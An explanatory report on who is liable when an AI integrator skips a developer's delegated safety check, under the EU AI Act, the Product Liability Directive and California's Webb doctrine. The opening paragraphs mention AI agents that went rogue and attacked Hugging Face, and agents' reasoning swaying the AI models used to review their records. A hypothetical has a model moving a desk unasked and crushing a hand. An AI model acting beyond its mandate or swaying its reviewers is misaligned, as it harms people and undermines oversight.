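METR does not appear to have published its findings. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the investigation as under way in October. METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents as of 23 November, but this is weak evidence that none was published, because the list also omits METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack.

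Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with this one. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. The second is a November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

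The terms of access can limit an investigation, as they did in METR's earlier work for OpenAI. The agents' activity had lasted two months, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR also used AI models to analyse the records, and its chief scientist said that the agents' reasoning often swayed those models. Anthropic's terms are broader, but its description of them mentions only access to its own transcripts and staff, so METR may be unable to establish what Irregular's engineers believed they had to check.

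## Who is liable when an integrator omits a check

If a developer tells an integrator to do a check, nobody does it, and someone gets hurt, either or both companies may have to pay. A regulator may fine a company for breaking a law such as the EU's AI Act. The injured person may sue for compensation, which a developer can owe even if it has broken no regulation. The developer and integrator may also claim money from each other under their contract.

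### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026

Under the AI Act, a company is a *provider* if it develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name. If a firm builds a loan-scoring tool on a model rented from an AI laboratory, the firm is the provider of the tool and the laboratory is the provider of the model.

Most of the duties relevant to delegated checks cover only high-risk systems. In July 2026, days before many of these duties were due to start, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee the rules were both late.

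| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Give integrators documentation on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | The model's developer | 2 August 2025 |
| Supply instructions for use (Article 13) | The high-risk system's provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cooperate when another company becomes the provider, and agree in writing on what suppliers will share (Article 25) | The original provider; the new provider and its suppliers | The same dates |
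| Follow the instructions, oversee the system and monitor it (Article 26) | The high-risk system's deployer | The same dates |

The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The later date covers AI in products that already need outside approval, such as some medical devices. Article 9, which requires providers to control risks by design before relying on instructions, moved to the same dates.

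Article 53 was not postponed. Under the original timetable in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, it took effect in August 2025, a year before the EU could fine model developers.

The postponed duties won't apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A loan-scoring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

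### What the Act lets a developer hand over

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that provides a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of that documentation, including the model's intended tasks, usage policies, input and output formats, and the technical means needed to integrate it. The list doesn't mention any safety test for the integrator to run, so a developer could supply every item without delegating any checks. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give integrators this documentation unless the model is powerful enough for the EU AI Act to classify it as posing systemic risk.

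Articles 13 and 26 will do more, because together they can make a delegated check a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system's instructions to describe human oversight measures and any necessary maintenance, including how often to do it, and its *Article 26* requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow them. Suppose the instructions for the loan-scoring tool require lenders to compare approval rates between groups every month. From December 2027, a lender that never made the comparison would probably be breaking the Act as well as its contract.

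This gives providers a reason to write checks carefully. Article 13 requires instructions to be complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers, and an instruction such as "test appropriately" would arguably fall short. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that even using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

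An integrator can also take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way and, like some of the NHS bodies, might not realise that the rules cover it.

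The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still supply the new provider with technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is reasonable for a company whose customer ignored a warning, but it leaves the customer responsible for checks it may not have the information to do.

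Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or other components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers of open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer would reach an agreement with everyone who downloads its model, though the licence might serve as one. This matters more now that the Digital Omnibus has made breaches of these cooperation and agreement duties punishable by fines.

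### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act's duties give an injured person no automatic right to compensation. The main new law on compensation is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while those already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

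The directive treats software as a product, which settles an old argument. A recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* names AI systems among its examples. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, only natural persons have a right to compensation, so the furniture shop could not use the directive to recover its double refunds.

According to the European Parliament's summary, liability extends to whoever made a defective component. A language model inside a product probably counts as a component, whether the integrator downloads it or rents it. The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. But if the model is defective, the integrator's skipped test does not reduce what the developer owes the injured person, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer cut its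 liability by showing that someone else's omission also contributed to the harm.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect full compensation from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable for it itself, unless the harm came from a part it didn't affect. A firm that retrained a downloaded model and weakened its safeguards could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

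The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Proving these could be very hard with an AI system, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Records of delegated checks could be important evidence.

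Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists three that have finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The last of the three finished in July 2026, so others may have done so since. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

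The national laws will differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts differ on disclosure, compensation for non-material harm, and the defence that nobody could have known of the defect at the time. It warns that claimants may shop around for the most favourable country. In September the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported that most states were staying close to the directive's text but differed on defences and on what counts as excessive difficulty.

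### When a US supplier may rely on an intermediary

American liability law differs by state, but many states let a supplier meet its duty to warn by informing an intermediary rather than the end user. The best-known version is the learned-intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company can generally warn the doctor, who knows the patient and can explain the risks, instead of warning each patient.

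The sophisticated-intermediary doctrine applies a similar idea to other products. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). In the 1970s, William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe at work that carried no warning. He developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, and sued several companies, including Special Electric. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville.

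Special Electric argued that it didn't need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos. The jury found it liable and assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric, 49% to Johns-Manville and 33% to others. The trial judge threw out the verdict against Special Electric, but the appeal court and then the Supreme Court disagreed with the judge.

Under *Webb*, a supplier has a defence if it proves two things.

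1. It adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

To decide whether a supplier reasonably relied on a buyer to pass on a warning, a jury considers how serious the risk was, how likely the buyer was to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly.

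Special Electric had trouble with both parts. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but no evidence showed that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. The record also didn't show that Special Electric had actually counted on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

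The second part matters most for delegated checks. After an accident, a developer would need evidence from its dealings with the customer, such as a contract assigning the test or a request for the result. Showing that the customer was a competent software firm would not be enough.

Applying *Webb* to AI is an analogy, since the case concerned warnings about asbestos. *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*, a post on the law firm blog Class Dismissed, suggests that the ruling could apply to many types of component supplier. An earlier case discussed in *Webb*, *Persons v. Salomon*, is closer to a delegated check. A maker of ski bindings knew that they didn't work with certain untreated boots. It told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots, but did not warn skiers. When a skier's bindings failed to release in a fall, the court held that the maker had done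 enough, because it had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to take care.

An AI laboratory that rents out its model may find it harder than the asbestos broker to argue that it couldn't reach the user. The broker never dealt with the people who handled the pipe, but the laboratory's model writes the replies the user reads and could include a warning in them. A developer of downloadable weights is more like the broker.

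Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result in *Webb* but thought the first part of the test was too generous. She would require a supplier to warn the buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger, because a warning is so easy to give. If every company may assume that the next one should know of the danger, the warning might never reach anyone. Her argument applies well to AI, since a laboratory can add a sentence to its documentation far more easily than it can find out what thousands of integrators know.

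The *Webb* defence may also discourage developers from ignoring signs that an integrator is omitting checks. A supplier can't reasonably rely on a buyer to warn users if it ignores known facts that point to a substantial risk that the buyer won't. A laboratory that asked for test results, received none and kept the service running would therefore have a weaker defence than one that received a convincing but false report. A laboratory that never asked would find it harder to prove actual reliance, and the court suggested that for a serious hazard a supplier may need to inquire about the buyer's practices.

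California also protects the supplier of a non-defective component, unless the supplier took part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. Checking a test record probably wouldn't count as taking part, but helping to design the finished application might.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 (Senate Bill 24-205) that would have required some checks on AI to prevent discrimination. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Developers would have had to give deployers the information needed to assess a system's impact, and most deployers would have had to carry out the assessment.

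In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, which gave it more time to consider changes. A company should confirm the current text and start date before relying on the 2024 version. That version left enforcement to the state's attorney general and gave individuals no right to sue under it, so someone hurt by a product would have had to sue on another legal basis.

### What a contract can and cannot do

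A contract can make a developer's request binding on the integrator even where no law does. It can also specify which of them bears the cost.

| Term | What the developer gets | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Permission to inspect test records or systems | Worth little if the developer never uses it |
| Evidence duty | A test record before launch | The record may be false or out of date |
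| Notification duty | Prompt news of failed tests, incidents and changes | The integrator has to notice them first |
| Indemnity | Repayment of compensation the developer has paid | The integrator may not have the money |

The developer can bar the integrator from proceeding until it provides the required evidence, and can require it to carry insurance that backs the indemnity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies don't require integrators to submit review results, so a developer that wants them has to require them in a separate agreement.

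A contract can't take away the rights of an injured person who never signed it. The Product Liability Directive also rules out contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability toward an injured person. The laboratory and the software firm can agree that the firm will pay for everything, but the customer can still sue the laboratory, which then has to collect from the firm.

### A crushed hand

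Suppose the furniture shop starts selling a motorised desk under its own name in January 2027. The software firm builds an assistant that raises and lowers the desk when the customer asks, and writes the software that stops the motor if the desk touches something. The laboratory's contract requires the firm to lower the desk onto a foam block before launch and confirm that it stops. The firm skips the test to meet the launch date, so it misses a bug that disables the stop.

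A customer asks the assistant to lower the desk, and the desk crushes their hand. Treatment and lost earnings come to 60,000, and a court values the pain and suffering at 40,000. Both amounts are in euros or dollars, depending on the court.

The AI Act's high-risk duties would not decide this case. They don't yet apply, and under the Digital Omnibus they won't apply directly to machinery, which would probably include the desk. Separate machinery rules largely cover it instead.

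In an EU country that has adopted the directive, the customer can claim from the shop, which sold the desk as its own, and from the firm, which made the defective software. Neither can avoid liability by showing that it was careful. The laboratory probably owes nothing, because the model did what the customer asked and the defect was elsewhere in the desk's design.

In California the shop and the firm would probably be liable too. The laboratory could argue that it supplied a sound component and took no part in the integration. If the customer claimed that the laboratory should have warned desk owners, the laboratory could cite *Webb* and use the contract as evidence that it relied on the firm.

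The two systems differ more if the model contributed to the accident. Suppose the customer only asked how to lower the desk, and the model lowered it. A European court could find the model defective as well. The customer could then collect the full 100,000 from the laboratory, even though the firm's test would have prevented the injury.

Suppose the customer sues in California for negligence because the laboratory knew that its model sometimes acted on questions and didn't tell desk owners. The jury considers the three factors from *Webb*. A crushed hand is a serious injury, and the laboratory could have had the model ask for confirmation before moving anything. If the laboratory also knew that the firm had sent no test result, its reliance on the firm would look unreasonable.

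Suppose the jury rejects the defence and assigns 60% of the fault to the firm, 25% to the shop and 15% to the laboratory. In a California negligence case, the customer can collect all the economic losses from any one defendant, but only that defendant's own share of damages for pain and suffering. The laboratory could therefore have to pay up to

60,000 + 0.15 × 40,000 = 66,000

although its share of the total is only 15,000.

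| | EU, under the directive | California, by analogy with *Webb* |
|---|---|---|
| Model worked properly | Laboratory probably owes nothing | Laboratory probably owes nothing |
| Model contributed to the accident | Up to 100,000, whatever the firm omitted | Nothing on the warning claim if the defence succeeds; up to 66,000 if it fails |
| Laboratory knew that no test result had arrived | Makes no difference to the customer's claim, but may affect how the companies split the cost | Weakens the defence |

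California law could be harsher on the companies if the customer won on strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. Each company in the same chain of distribution can then be liable for the full amount, including damages for pain and suffering.

The indemnity matters only after the customer has been paid. In the EU case, the laboratory might pay the customer 100,000, which the firm has promised to repay in full. If the firm has only 30,000 in insurance and assets, the laboratory is still 70,000 short. It could ask the shop for a contribution, but the shop never promised to cover the firm's mistakes and may argue that it also relied on the missing test.
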